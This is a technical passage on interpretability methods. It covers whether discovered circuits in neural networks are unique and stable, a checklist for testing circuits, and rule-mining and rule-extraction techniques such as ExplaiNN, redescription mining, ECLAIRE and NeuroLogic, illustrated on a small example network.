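Suppose we add exact copies of h1 and h2 to the example network, with the same output weights, and call them h4 and h5. This doubles y but changes no answers. Under zero ablation, four circuits now get every input right on their own: h1 and h2, h4 and h5, h1 and h5, and h4 and h2. We can't use faithfulness to identify which of them is the mechanism. Testing completeness reveals the problem, because the network still works after we ablate any one of the four circuits.

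Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the valid explanations of small MLPs trained on Boolean functions. Their first strategy was to find circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour, then list the logical interpretations that fit each circuit. Their second was to start with an algorithm and look for ways to map it onto the network. For one XOR network, the first strategy gave 85 error-free circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. The second gave 159 minimal mappings. They also found 3,209 circuits in part of a network that recognises handwritten digits.

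*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that small Boolean networks have many more equivalent circuits when their hidden layers are larger, and more when their tasks are simpler. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit.

Whether it matters that many circuits fit the same network depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the 85 circuits can predict the XOR network's answers, but someone who wants to know how the network computes XOR has no basis for choosing among them.

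Chen and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. They found one circuit for indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of roughly 32,500. Each was 100% accurate with every other edge set to zero, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either. Their heads and MLP blocks overlapped more, at 64.2%, so the circuits largely connect the same components in different ways. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits with an edge overlap of 18.5%.

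Unlike the copied neurons above, these circuits also pass a completeness test. Removing either one reduces the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Removing the smaller circuit has this effect even though 93% of the larger one's edges remain, so either the edges they share are important or the remaining edges interfere.

Further results suggest that a few shared edges are very important. Chen and colleagues intersected many circuits and were left with three edges that are 86.7% accurate on their own. When they excluded these three from the search, it found no circuit for the full task with more than 80% accuracy.

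The researchers still argue that the three edges are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, and when they split the task by the order of the names, the search found circuits without any of the three. However, removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%. Splitting the task also makes it much easier, because in each part the right answer is always the first name or always the second. The experiments show that most of a circuit can be replaced, but they don't rule out a small common core.

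### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also try to prove that we should expect circuits with little overlap. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to each of the model's output scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. They list these sums for every prompt and output score, and round each one to a grid with spacing δ. If there are more possible circuits than grid cells, two circuits must share a cell, so their sums differ by at most δ for every prompt and output score.

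If the cells are crowded enough, some cell must contain two circuits with few edges in common, because only a limited number of circuits overlap heavily with any given one. For the last step, suppose the model's top score always exceeds the second-highest by at least γ (here a margin, not the slope used above). Then any circuit whose scores are all within γ/2 of the full model's must give the same answers.

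In this last step, Chen and colleagues assume that two circuits in the same cell are both close to the full model. The counting doesn't justify this assumption, because the circuits match each other but could both be far from the model.

The proof also leaves out normalisation layers, replaces removed edges with zeros and assumes that contributions add. This last assumption is a reasonable approximation for small changes, but the circuits in the experiments leave out about 96% of the edges.

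The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof has one edge for each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, so there are at most 2^156 circuits. If we record two scores per prompt and allow only two grid cells per score, 78 prompts give 2^156 cells. With 78 or more prompts, the count no longer guarantees that any two circuits share a cell, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

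### How much circuits change from one analysis to the next

Even if a behaviour had only one correct circuit, noise could cause different analyses to find different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) distinguishes this instability from non-uniqueness, where several circuits are equally valid. More data can reduce noise, but it can't help researchers choose between equally valid circuits.

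Researchers tested gradient-based circuit discovery on three language models and three tasks. For each dataset, they made 100 new versions by sampling its examples with replacement, and used each version to search for a circuit. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, where 1 means identical. It was 0.79 when they generated fresh datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was about half the mean. When the effect was estimated with a common gradient-based method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

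The settings mattered even more. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to produce a later year than the one in the prompt. One combination gave a circuit of 28 edges that disagreed with the full model on 19% of examples. Another gave a circuit of 10 edges that disagreed on 20%, and the two circuits had only three edges in common. But on the other two tasks, every circuit disagreed with this model on at least 69% of examples, so we can learn little from the variation there about circuits that work.

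Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would report the same thing. The study combined published choices of discovery method, ablation, metric, size threshold, prompts and random seed into 15,840 analyses of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit under a selection rule fixed in advance. A program then turned each circuit into the kind of short statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing where the behaviour is located and how widely it is spread.

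Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour was distributed and in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it was sparse and in the late layers. Pairs of circuits had a median overlap of 4% of their edges. The choice of metric had the most influence, but pairs of analyses that used the same metric still gave different statements 59.4% of the time.

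Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 67.7% of pairs, compared with 73.2% for the discovered circuits. Large circuits lower the random rate, because any random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every attention head and MLP block and so always produces the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. The discovered circuits therefore do contain information about the model. Differences in size account for much of their disagreement, but not all of it. The study covers one model and one task.

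### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Two circuits with different edges may still compute the same thing in the same way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to produce D. They drew the words from four frequency bands and added a control set that followed natural word frequencies. Three searches for each word set in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

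The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rarer words were larger. But edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also improved accuracy on the other bands, which is evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands without disrupting the computation. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges.

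A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. The main experiment could still have missed accuracy differences below one to three percentage points, depending on the model. It also didn't test for specialisation inside a component, such as among the neurons of an MLP block.

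Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable, citing a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. Kappa measures how often two circuits are right or wrong on the same prompts, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. But a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time. Circuits that can't do the task are unlikely to share a mechanism for it. However, kappa was also below 0.05 for the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate, so even good circuits made different mistakes.

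The choice of search method may explain some of the conflict. Makou and colleagues used ACDC, whose circuits kept 79–99% of the original accuracy in the larger models. Circuits of the same size found by a gradient-based method kept only 2–15%. Mahale used gradient-based methods, as did Méloux and colleagues.

Makou and colleagues also found that many evaluations overstate how well circuits perform. If a circuit includes one edge from a component, researchers often leave all of that component's outgoing edges intact during the test. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

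### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against one source of instability, small changes to the dataset. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the algorithm on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
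3. Include a component if it is in the circuit in more than a share τ of runs, and exclude it if it is absent in more than a share τ. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out of the certified circuit.

These decisions hold, with 99.9% confidence, for up to r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For images, the usual settings are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. A new example has a 60% chance of being deleted in any run and so having no effect. One change can therefore alter a component's inclusion rate by at most 40 percentage points, so a rate above 95% stays above 55%, and a majority of runs would still include the component. If we repeated the whole procedure on the changed dataset, however, the rate might fall below 95% and leave the component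 undecided. With larger datasets, Anani and colleagues could cover up to 59 changes.

The certified circuits were also smaller. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they had 58% fewer edges than ordinary circuits and the same 100% accuracy. In an image classifier, certified circuits for individual classes were 95% accurate, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network.

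The image results are weaker evidence than they seem. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit would score 100% even if it answered "crocodile" to every image. A faithful circuit should also reproduce the network's mistakes, but on one set of difficult images the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network 7%.

The guarantee applies to one discovery algorithm with fixed settings, so it doesn't cover a change of metric or ablation method. It also doesn't show that the circuit is faithful, since an algorithm that always returned the same useless circuit would pass, or that no other circuit would do as well. Anani and colleagues contrast their guarantee with one by Hadad and colleagues, which certifies that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. That method relies on exact verification and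 so far works only for small models.

### A checklist for testing a circuit

- Test the circuit on inputs that played no part in finding it, including some of a different kind. Count the errors on individual inputs as well as averaging, because opposite errors can cancel.
- Compare it with random circuits of exactly the same size. In the example network, the three possible pairs of neurons score 100%, 75% and 50% under zero ablation, so 75% would be an unremarkable score for a pair.
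- Repeat the test with zero, mean and resample ablation, keeping only the neurons or edges that the circuit names. If it works with just one kind of ablation, say so when reporting the result.
- Search again on resampled data and report how much the circuits overlap. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100 resamples and an average overlap above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable.
- Write down a prediction that could turn out to be false, and then test it. The most useful predictions are those on which a rival explanation disagrees, as with the input x1 = 2 that showed what h2 measures.

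## Mining rules about which neurons are active together

To mine rules, researchers record which neurons are active on many inputs and search the record for regularities. They don't have to choose a behaviour and a metric first, as they do when finding a circuit, where the result can depend heavily on both. In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) used an algorithm called ExplaiNN to mine rules from image classifiers.

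ExplaiNN produces co-activation rules of the form X → Y, which state that the neurons in Y (the tail) are usually active when those in X (the head) are. A rule's confidence is the proportion of inputs meeting its condition that also meet its conclusion.

### From activations to a table

ExplaiNN works on two layers at a time. We run the network on a dataset and binarise every activation, writing 1 if it is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Zero is a natural threshold for ReLU neurons, whose activations are 0 or positive. This gives a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. The output layer has one column per label, with a 1 for the label the network predicts.

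The search starts at the output and works backwards. In the first rules, the heads are labels and the tails are neurons in the last hidden layer, so a rule might be that five particular neurons are usually active when the answer is "pug". Those five neurons then form the head of a new rule, whose tail lies one layer earlier. Linking rules in this way traces the answer back towards the image, so the arrows run against the direction of the computation.

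### Why ordinary rule mining finds too much

Ordinary rule mining was first used on shopping records to find products that people buy together. It keeps every rule whose frequency and confidence exceed chosen thresholds. Because it evaluates each rule separately, it returns many rules that describe the same regularity.

Suppose ten neurons in one layer and ten in the next are always active together. Any of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of one group can be the head of a rule, and any of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of the other can be the tail, so this one pattern produces 1,046,529 rules. Stricter thresholds can't separate them, because they all have the same frequency and a confidence of 1. Fischer (2022) develops the method further in the doctoral thesis *more than the sum of its parts*, and notes that ordinary methods typically return millions of rules even for small datasets.

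### Choosing rules by the length of a message

ExplaiNN scores whole sets of rules by the principle of minimum description length. The best set is the one that encodes the data in the fewest bits, counting the bits needed to encode the rules themselves.

Without any rules, we can describe the table to someone who has never seen it by stating, separately for each column, in which rows the neuron is on. If it is on in m of n rows, there are C(n, m) = n! / (m!·(n − m)!) possible choices of rows, so we need log2 C(n, m) bits to identify the right one. We need a few more bits to send m.

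A rule X → Y can shorten the message because the recipient already has the columns for X. The rule applies in the rows where X is on, and it holds in those where Y is on too. For a single neuron in the tail, the cost becomes

log2 C(rows where the rule applies, rows where it holds) + log2 C(all rows, other rows where the neuron is on)

plus the cost of stating the rule. Take 1,000 inputs and two neurons, a and b, each active on 200 of them, with 190 inputs in common. The column for a costs 717 bits either way. The cost of b depends on whether we use the rule a → b:

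| What we send | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| which of a's 200 rows also have b on | – | log2 C(200, 190) ≈ 54 bits |
| the remaining rows where b is on | log2 C(1000, 200) ≈ 717 bits | log2 C(1000, 10) ≈ 78 bits |
| the rule itself | – | about 9 bits |
| total for b | 717 bits | 141 bits |

The rule saves 576 bits, so ExplaiNN would accept it. If a and b were unrelated, we would expect them to share only 40 rows. Encoding b would then take about 770 bits with the rule, more than without it, so ExplaiNN would reject the rule. Redundant rules also fail, because once a → b has accounted for 190 of b's rows, another rule can't save the bits for those rows again.

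A rule can also have several neurons in its tail. The supplement to *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules* gives an example with 100 rows and four columns. Neuron A is on in 40 rows, and B and C are both on in 30 of those. The rule A → B, C shortens the whole message from 376 to 284 bits. Because one list of 30 rows is enough for both B and C, the algorithm can save bits by grouping neurons that behave alike.

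### Conditions with "at least k"

Strict AND conditions work badly on noisy data. Suppose a head contains three neurons, and each independently fails to activate on 10% of the inputs where it should. All three are active on only 73% of those inputs, but at least two are active on 97%.

ExplaiNN therefore lets a rule apply when at least k of the neurons in its head are active. The condition is an OR when k = 1 and an AND when k equals the number of neurons in the head. The algorithm chooses the k that gives the shortest message. When the head consists of labels, k must be 1 because the network assigns only one label to each image. A head containing "husky" and "malamute" then covers every image that the network assigns to either breed.

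A rule may also count as holding when only some of its tail neurons are active, but we then have to send corrections for the exceptions, which lengthen the message. ExplaiNN builds on GRAB, an earlier algorithm by Fischer and Vreeken that allowed only AND conditions.

### The search

Two layers of 20 neurons each allow about a trillion combinations of head and tail, and the aim is to find the best set of rules, not just the best rule. ExplaiNN can't try every set, so it uses a greedy search:

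1. For each neuron y in the tail layer, list the neurons or labels x for which x → y has a confidence above a threshold θ, starting with the highest.
2. Try the top entry as the head, then the top two, and so on, with every possible k. Keep the version that saves the most bits, if any does.
3. Take pairs of rules whose heads differ by at most µ members. Join their tails, and try both the union and the intersection of their heads.
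4. Accept merges that shorten the message, and repeat until no merge does.

Lowering θ or raising µ widens the search but slows it down. According to Fischer's thesis, the worst-case running time grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons in the tail layer, though the search is much faster in practice.

The list in step 1 can leave out neurons that are informative only in combination. If we mined the example network forwards, from inputs to hidden neurons, x1 and x2 would each have a confidence of 0.5 for h2. With θ at 0.5, neither would be listed, even though h2 is always on when x1 and x2 are both on.

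### Rules for the example network

To apply the method to the example network, we repeat each of its eight inputs 1,000 times, which gives 8,000 rows. Of these, 4,000 are labelled "exactly one" and 4,000 are labelled "not exactly one". After we binarise the activations, h1 is on in 6,000 rows, h2 in 2,000 and h3 in 4,000.

| Rule | Confidence | Bits without the rule | Bits with the rule | Saving |
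|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one → h1 | 1 | 6,484 | 6,484 | 0 |
| not exactly one → h1 | 0.5 | 6,484 | 11,987 | −5,503 |
| not exactly one → h2 | 0.5 | 6,484 | 3,994 | 2,490 |
| exactly one → h3 | 0.5 | 7,993 | 10,477 | −2,484 |

Stating a rule takes about 15 more bits. The only rule left is "not exactly one → h2", and ExplaiNN evaluates it only if θ is below 0.5.

The rule "exactly one → h1" has no exceptions, but it fails because of the particular code used. Without the rule, we have to identify the 6,000 rows where h1 is on, which takes as many bits as identifying the 2,000 where it is off. The rule gives us 4,000 of the 6,000 rows, but we still have to pick the other 2,000 from all 8,000, which takes the same number of bits. The recipient could have worked out that none of those 2,000 rows has the label "exactly one". A code that used this fact would pick them from the 4,000 rows without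 that label and save 2,490 bits, as much as the rule for h2 does.

One layer further back, ExplaiNN would find "h2 → x1, x2", which has a confidence of 1 and saves about 3,019 bits. The full trace links "not exactly one" to h2 and then to both inputs being on, which is correct for half of the "not exactly one" cases. In the other half, both inputs, h1 and h2 are all off, so there are no active neurons for a rule to link to "not exactly one".

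The network answers "exactly one" precisely when h1 is on and h2 is off. ExplaiNN can't express this, because its rules have no NOT. Some methods that extract rules for predicting a network's answer do allow NOT.

The savings also depend on the number of rows. If we used each input only once, the rule for h2 would save 2.2 bits, which is fewer than we need to state the rule. A rule therefore needs enough supporting data to be worth adding, which protects against chance patterns. But ExplaiNN counts each copy of a repeated input as new evidence, even though the copy adds no new information about the network. Near-duplicate images in a real dataset could inflate the savings in the same way.

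### What ExplaiNN found

Fischer and colleagues first tested ExplaiNN on synthetic tables of 10,000 rows, in which they had planted between 10 and 500 rules with up to five items in each head and tail. ExplaiNN recovered the rules with high precision and recall and returned no redundant ones. It still did well when the table contained almost as much noise as signal. This shows that the search works when the data contain rules of the right form, but not that trained networks contain such rules.

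They then trained a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. They counted each position in a filter's grid as a separate neuron, so a rule can show where in the image a filter is active as well as for which digits. In one filter, a rule linked 4 and 9 to the positions of the top-left stroke that both digits share. Another filter detected horizontal edges, and a group of its positions covered the top stroke of 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. A third was active around the digit instead of on it. Average activations for each digit mostly showed the digit itself, so they didn't reveal these shared parts.

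For larger networks, the researchers combined the rules with prototypes, which are images that a program generates to strongly activate a neuron or group of neurons. Prototypes are most useful when we know which neurons to group, and the rules identify those groups. The researchers tested this mainly on VGG-S, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

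One rule linked seven dog breeds, including the pug, the Pekinese and the shih-tzu, to five neurons in the last hidden layer. The prototype for all five neurons together showed the flat face typical of these breeds, while the prototypes for single neurons showed little that was recognisable. Other rules concerned huskies and malamutes, which look very similar. The prototype for the neurons linked to both breeds showed their common features. The prototype for the neurons linked only to huskies showed a sharper, more defined head, and the one for the neurons linked only to malamutes showed fluffier fur.

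Rules can also split a single class into subgroups. For Great Danes, ExplaiNN found three groups of neurons, each matching a different coat colour and pattern. A prototype for the whole class mixed all three coats and was hard to interpret.

Some traces ran through several layers. For "totem pole", neuron groups in the last two hidden layers gave prototypes resembling carved animal ornaments, and groups in the last convolutional layer detected parts such as the vertical pole and the roof-like top. A trace for nine dog breeds pointed to a possible weakness in the network, which may have learned the pose as well as the animal. The trace's prototypes showed animals from the side, with paws at the bottom of the image and faces and clouds at the top, and side views of dogs are common in the training photographs.

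The researchers also compared VGG-S with a version trained further to recognise 102 kinds of flower. They took the neuron groups that the rules linked to each flower and made prototypes for the same neurons in the original network. The two sets of prototypes were almost identical, though the colours were less intense in the original. Both contained animal features such as eyes and beaks. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the extra training mostly rerouted existing information instead of creating new features.

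All these readings depend on someone judging what the prototypes show, which the researchers acknowledge leaves room for interpretation. The experiments took minutes for the digits and flowers and up to six hours for ImageNet. They produced between a few hundred and 3,000 rules, far fewer than ordinary mining produces but still too many to study one by one.

### Removing the neurons that the rules name

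Neurons can be active together without affecting the answer, so Fischer and colleagues also tested their rules by intervention. For each class in VGG-S, they set to zero the weights to that class from all the last-layer neurons that the rules linked to it. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen weights leading to that class. In every class, accuracy fell much further when they used the rules to choose the weights, and in most classes it fell to 0. The network often predicted a closely related class instead, such as "dumbbell" for a barbell or "monastery" for a palace.

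This is causal evidence that the network relies on these neurons to predict the class, but only for the last step, from the final hidden layer to the output. No such test supports the rules between hidden layers, so most of the totem pole trace is still based on correlations. The researchers also removed all of a class's neurons at once, so the result doesn't show that the neurons in any one rule work as a group.

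The comparison with random weights is also a weak test. A neuron that is off contributes nothing through its weights, so removing weights at random will often remove nothing that matters for a given image. A stricter test would compare the named neurons with others that are equally active on the class. It would also help to measure how far the score for the class falls, because the other 999 scores stay the same and even a modest fall can leave a similar class with the highest score.

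In the example network, the test would support "not exactly one → h2". Removing h2's output weight makes the network get half of the "not exactly one" cases wrong, whereas removing h1's or h3's leaves them all right. But ExplaiNN found no rule for h1, even though removing its weight makes the network get every "exactly one" case wrong. A removal test can therefore support the rules we have without revealing the neurons that the search missed.

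### What the rules leave out

Binarising discards the size of each activation. In the example network, h1 is 1 when one input is on and 2 when both are. These two cases need different answers, but binarising records h1 as "on" in both. Fischer and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for rules that are easy to read.

Reducing activations to "on" or "off" may lose more information in language models. The activations of gated neurons are rarely exactly 0, so there is no obvious threshold. A threshold at zero would count all negative activations as "off", although they can have a meaning of their own. Fischer and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left attention-based models to future work.

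The rules also miss inhibition. A neuron that suppresses a class is usually off when the network chooses that class, so it won't appear in the rules for that class. For example, h2 lowers the score for "exactly one", but its only rule is for the opposite label. We can guess from that rule that h2 suppresses "exactly one" because there are only two labels. But in a network with 1,000 labels, a neuron that suppresses "husky" might appear only in rules for a few unrelated classes where it happens to be active.

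The rules also don't show whether a neuron helps cause the answer or is only correlated with it. Suppose that in our 8,000 inputs, x3 is on exactly when the answer is "not exactly one". The rule "not exactly one → h3" then has a confidence of 1 and saves 7,993 bits, over three times as much as the rule for h2, even though h3 has an output weight of 0. In this case, the removal test would expose the mistake, because removing h3's weight changes nothing. Grouping neurons by attribution instead of activity would also avoid it, since h3's attribution score is always 0.

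### Keeping the size of activations

Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber (2025), in *A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models*, use ranges of activation instead of on-off values. They look for redescriptions, which are sets of conditions that pick out the same inputs in different terms. For example, one condition might concern a neuron's activation and another a patient's test results. They measure how closely the sets of inputs match with the Jaccard index, which is the same as the IoU score used earlier for neuron descriptions.

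In a network trained to assess dementia, for example, one neuron's activation was between 0 and 0.485 for nearly the same patients who scored between 1 and 10 on a clinical dementia scale. The two groups had a Jaccard index of 0.83 and shared 125 patients. Unlike an ExplaiNN rule, the relation runs in both directions, so it also covers patients who meet only one condition.

Redescriptions can include AND, OR and NOT, so they can express what the example network does. The condition "h1 is on and h2 is not" matches "exactly one" with a Jaccard index of 1. So does "h1 is between 0.5 and 1.5", which needs only one neuron.

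The method can also compare different networks. Mihelčić and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on handwritten digits and found a redescription that matched one neuron in one network with a combination of five neurons in another and a more complicated condition in the third. In the training data, all three conditions held for 6,384 images, and 6,382 of those showed the digit 1. The researchers also compared pairs of trained networks with pairs that had random weights. They found matches for significantly more neurons in the trained pairs, so the matches partly reflect what the networks learned.

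This flexibility brings back the problem of too many rules. When the researchers compared one layer from each of two language models, 1,024 neurons in all, the method produced 317,284 redescriptions. The longest experiment, on four image classifiers, took 14 days on a server running 30 parallel threads. Its redescriptions had an average Jaccard index of only 0.39. The researchers sort the results by neuron to make them easier to search. They acknowledge that many conditions include very wide ranges, and we learn little from these about what a neuron does. Like co-activation rules, redescriptions show only what occurs together.

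### Rules from neurons to classes

Graph neural networks process graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and compute a list of activations for each node. In *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues mined these networks for rules of the form "active neurons → class". A rule's confidence depends on its direction. In the example network, "h2 → not exactly one" has a confidence of 1, but the reverse rule has a confidence of only 0.5.

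Their algorithm, INSIDE-GNN, also tries to avoid repetition. It scores each rule by how surprising it is, given what the previous rules have already revealed:

score = surprise in bits / (1 + 0.6 × number of neurons in the rule)

The lower the estimated probability that these neurons would be active together, the greater the surprise. The algorithm calculates a rule's score for each class and looks for rules whose scores differ greatly between the two classes. After choosing a rule, it updates the probability estimates, so a near copy of that rule scores poorly. The researchers kept at most ten rules per layer and class, which gave 20 to 60 rules for each of six networks.

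To measure how much these rules captured, the researchers trained a decision tree that received only the number of nodes matching each rule. The tree gave the same answer as the network on 86–98% of test graphs, though some of this agreement is uninformative because one class was much more common than the other in some datasets. The tree can also check that a count is zero, which the rules can't do. In the example network, it could get every answer right by testing whether h1 is on and h2 is off.

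In a network that detects mutagenic molecules, several rules corresponded to fragments that chemists already link with toxicity, such as parts of aromatic amines. Deleting the parts of graphs that the rules identified changed the network's answers far more often than deletions based on competing methods did, but the researchers had chosen the rules that scored highest on this same measure. When they kept only the parts that each method identified, a competing method called GNNExplainer preserved the network's answers better than the rules did on five of the six datasets.

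### Backbones

In *Identification and Uses of Deep Learning Backbones via Pattern Mining*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) define a neuron's influence on an input as the absolute value of its activation times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For each input, they count only the most influential neurons as active. They then look for a "backbone", a connected group of neurons, with at least one in every layer, that is active on as many inputs of a given kind as possible.

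If we use output weights, h3 has an influence of 0 in the example network and is excluded, whereas a method based only on activity might still include it. But taking absolute values hides inhibition. When x1 and x2 are both on, h1 and h2 each have an influence of 2, although one raises the output and the other lowers it.

Backbones can help detect errors. Livanos and Davidson built separate backbones for correct and incorrect answers in each class. They flagged an answer as a probable mistake if the active neurons resembled the backbone for incorrect answers but not the one for correct answers. In a network that detects birdsong in recordings, this caught nearly two-thirds of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct answers. Since there were only two possible answers, they could correct flagged answers by switching to the other one, which raised median accuracy from 85.2% to 91.3%.

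The method worked much less well on a network that identified 12 people from their faces with a median accuracy of 60%. It caught 21.4% of the network's mistakes and wrongly flagged 12.1% of its correct answers. It could suggest the right person for only about a third of the mistakes, and using its corrections would have lowered average accuracy. Livanos and Davidson think this is probably because there was little data, but they note that the method may also depend on the network being accurate or having only two classes to choose from.

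## Extracting rules that predict the output, and proving them

The rule "not exactly one → h2" describes which neuron tends to be on when the example network answers "not exactly one". To predict an answer, we need a rule that goes from neurons to answers, such as "if h1 is on and h2 is off, the answer is 'exactly one'". A set of these rules can replace the network, so we can measure the set's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network. Sometimes we can also prove that a rule has no exceptions, even among inputs that nobody has tried.

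### Working back through the layers

Researchers have extracted rules from trained networks since the late 1980s. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) traces the work back to Gallant, who read threshold neurons as logical ANDs, and to Towell and Shavlik, who derived rules from a network's weights. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 extraction methods. Some methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, while others also use its hidden layers.

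DeepRED (2016) starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards. It fits a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests) that predicts the answer from that layer's activations, and turns each path through the tree into a rule. It then replaces each condition in the rule with conditions on the previous layer. In the example network, "h1 is on" becomes "x1 is on or x2 is on", and "h2 is off" becomes "x1 is off or x2 is off". Combining each option from the first with each option from the second gives four rules. Two are correct, and the other two can never apply because they require the same input to be both on and off.

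The number of rules soon becomes unmanageable. If a rule has five conditions and each has four replacements, it becomes 1,024 rules, and the next layer multiplies them again. Some recent systems, such as *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), still extract rules between neighbouring layers.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids the problem by translating a whole rule at once. For each hidden layer, its algorithm, ECLAIRE, fits a tree that predicts the answer from that layer's activations. For each resulting rule, it marks the training inputs that meet all the conditions, then fits another tree that predicts these marks directly from the raw inputs.

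Translating a whole rule can be harder than translating its parts. In the example network, "h1 is on and h2 is off" is true when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on. A tree built one test at a time can't find a useful first test, because whichever input it tests, the rule is true in half of the cases on each side. DeepRED avoids this problem by translating the parts separately, since "h1 is on" just means that x1 or x2 is on, and "h2 is on" means that both are.

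ECLAIRE nevertheless did well on a larger version of this task. Each input had ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer was the XOR of the first two after rounding. The network had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons. An ordinary decision tree trained on the network's answers found no useful rule. DeepRED produced about 9,150 rules with a fidelity of 88.1%. ECLAIRE produced 87 rules with a fidelity of 91.4%, though two rules are enough to define XOR. On a harder task, recognising 26 letters, ECLAIRE's fidelity was only 55.7%, and DeepRED's was about 4%, no better than guessing.

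*CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) replaces the trees with an optimisation method that penalises every extra rule and condition. CGXplain first learns a rule set from the inputs and the network's answers, ignoring the hidden layers. It then searches each hidden layer for rules that predict where the first set goes wrong, and adds them only if they raise fidelity.

### Rules about the neurons themselves

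Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, write their rules about the neurons of a single layer and leave the translation into inputs until the end. Their method, NeuroLogic, has five steps:

1. For each neuron and class, find the threshold t with the highest purity, which is the share of inputs in the class with an activation of at least t plus the share of other inputs with an activation below t.
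2. For each class, keep the k neurons with the highest purity, and count each as on when it reaches its threshold.
3. Record which of these neurons are on and off for every training input in the class. Each distinct pattern becomes a list of conditions joined by AND, and OR joins the patterns.
4. Fit a decision tree to compress the result.
5. Translate each remaining neuron into a condition on the inputs.

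A purity of 2 means the neuron separates the class perfectly, and a purity of 1 means it doesn't help separate the class at all. In the example network, h1 is at least 1 for all the "exactly one" inputs and below 1 for half of the others, so its purity for "exactly one" is 1.5. No threshold on h2 gives a purity above 1, so h2 scores the same as the idle h3.

If we keep only h1, the best rule is "h1 is on", which is right in six cases out of eight. Adding h3 doesn't help. Adding h2 instead makes the rule exact, because all four "exactly one" inputs, and only those, have h1 on and h2 off. Purity misses h2 because it counts only how much more active a neuron is in the class, and h2 is useful because it is off there. If we also counted being less active, h2 would score 1.5. Ranking neurons by difference in averages, as described earlier for sparse probes, discards h1 instead.

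Rules extracted from larger networks can also include NOT. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, which extracts rules about the filters in the last layer of a convolutional network. One rule predicts "kitchen" when filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off. Such a rule explains little unless we know what the two filters detect.

### How well the rules match

Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with the earlier methods on XOR and three other tasks. Two of these are to predict whether breast tumours have oestrogen receptors and which of two types they are, and the third is to recognise gamma rays in telescope data. Each table cell gives the average fidelity, number of rules and running time.

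| Task | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4%, 87 rules, 6 s | 92.4%, 3.6 rules, 9 s | 90.3%, 10.8 rules, 1 s |
| tumour receptors | 94.7%, 48 rules, 124 s | 94.7%, 5.9 rules, 463 s | 92.7%, 5.8 rules, 6 s |
| tumour type | 89.4%, 30 rules, 175 s | 89.1%, 5.2 rules, 285 s | 92.0%, 3.6 rules, 2 s |
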